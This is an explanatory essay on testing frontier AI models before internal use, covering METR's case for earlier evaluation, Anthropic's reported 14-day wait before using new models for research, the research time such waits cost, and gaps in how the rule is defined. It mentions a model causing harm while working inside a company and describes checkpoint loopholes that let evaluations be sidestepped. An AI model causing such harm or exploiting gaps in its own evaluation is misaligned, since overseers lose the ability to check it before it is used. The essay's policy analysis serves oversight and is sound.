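Most outside testing happens shortly before public release, when the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argues that this is too late, because before release employees could misuse the model, the model could cause harm while working inside the company, and someone could steal its weights. METR therefore wants tests for dangerous capabilities earlier in development and better forecasts before training starts.

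A minimum testing period before internal use is one way to make testing happen earlier. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, aifuturesnotes warns against delaying only the public release while development and internal use continue. The developer could then keep improving its systems with a model that outsiders had never tried, widening the gap between what the company had and what the public knew about.

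Anthropic has adopted a limited version. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As Scripps News describes it, the rule does not cover other internal uses. The wait includes ten business days, half of what is considered appropriate for most full evaluations under the European code. Amodei acknowledged that setbacks in launching models, internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays".

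The better a new model is than the one it replaces, the more research time a company loses by waiting to use it. If the new model would let the company do research 20 per cent faster, then in 14 days with the old model its staff do work that would have taken $14/1.2$, or 11.7, days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. In a 28-day wait they would lose 4.7 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose seven days in a 14-day wait. The rule therefore delays research most when the model is a large advance, which is also when testing it matters most. Safety researchers have to wait as well, unless the rule exempts them.

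Competition also makes waiting harder, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals. No laws currently require outside evaluations, according to NPR. In the same announcement, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties and for risk assessments that cover models used internally. A common rule would spread the delay across developers, but it would need a definition of internal use that companies could not easily avoid.

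The start of a waiting period before use is hard to define because models rarely go from training to use in one step. Researchers try out checkpoints during a run, and some checkpoints may help with coding before the run ends. If the waiting period starts when training is complete, a company can use a nearly finished checkpoint without waiting. If it restarts with every new checkpoint, a developer who saves one each day can never use the latest. A workable rule might restart the period only when a short set of tests shows a material gain, or when the developer has added a new stage of training.

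Evaluators also need access to the model during the waiting period before the developer's staff start using it. If they receive the model on the twelfth day of a 14-day period, they have two days to test it. If the developer continues training in the meantime, staff will start using a different version on the fifteenth day from the one the evaluators tested.
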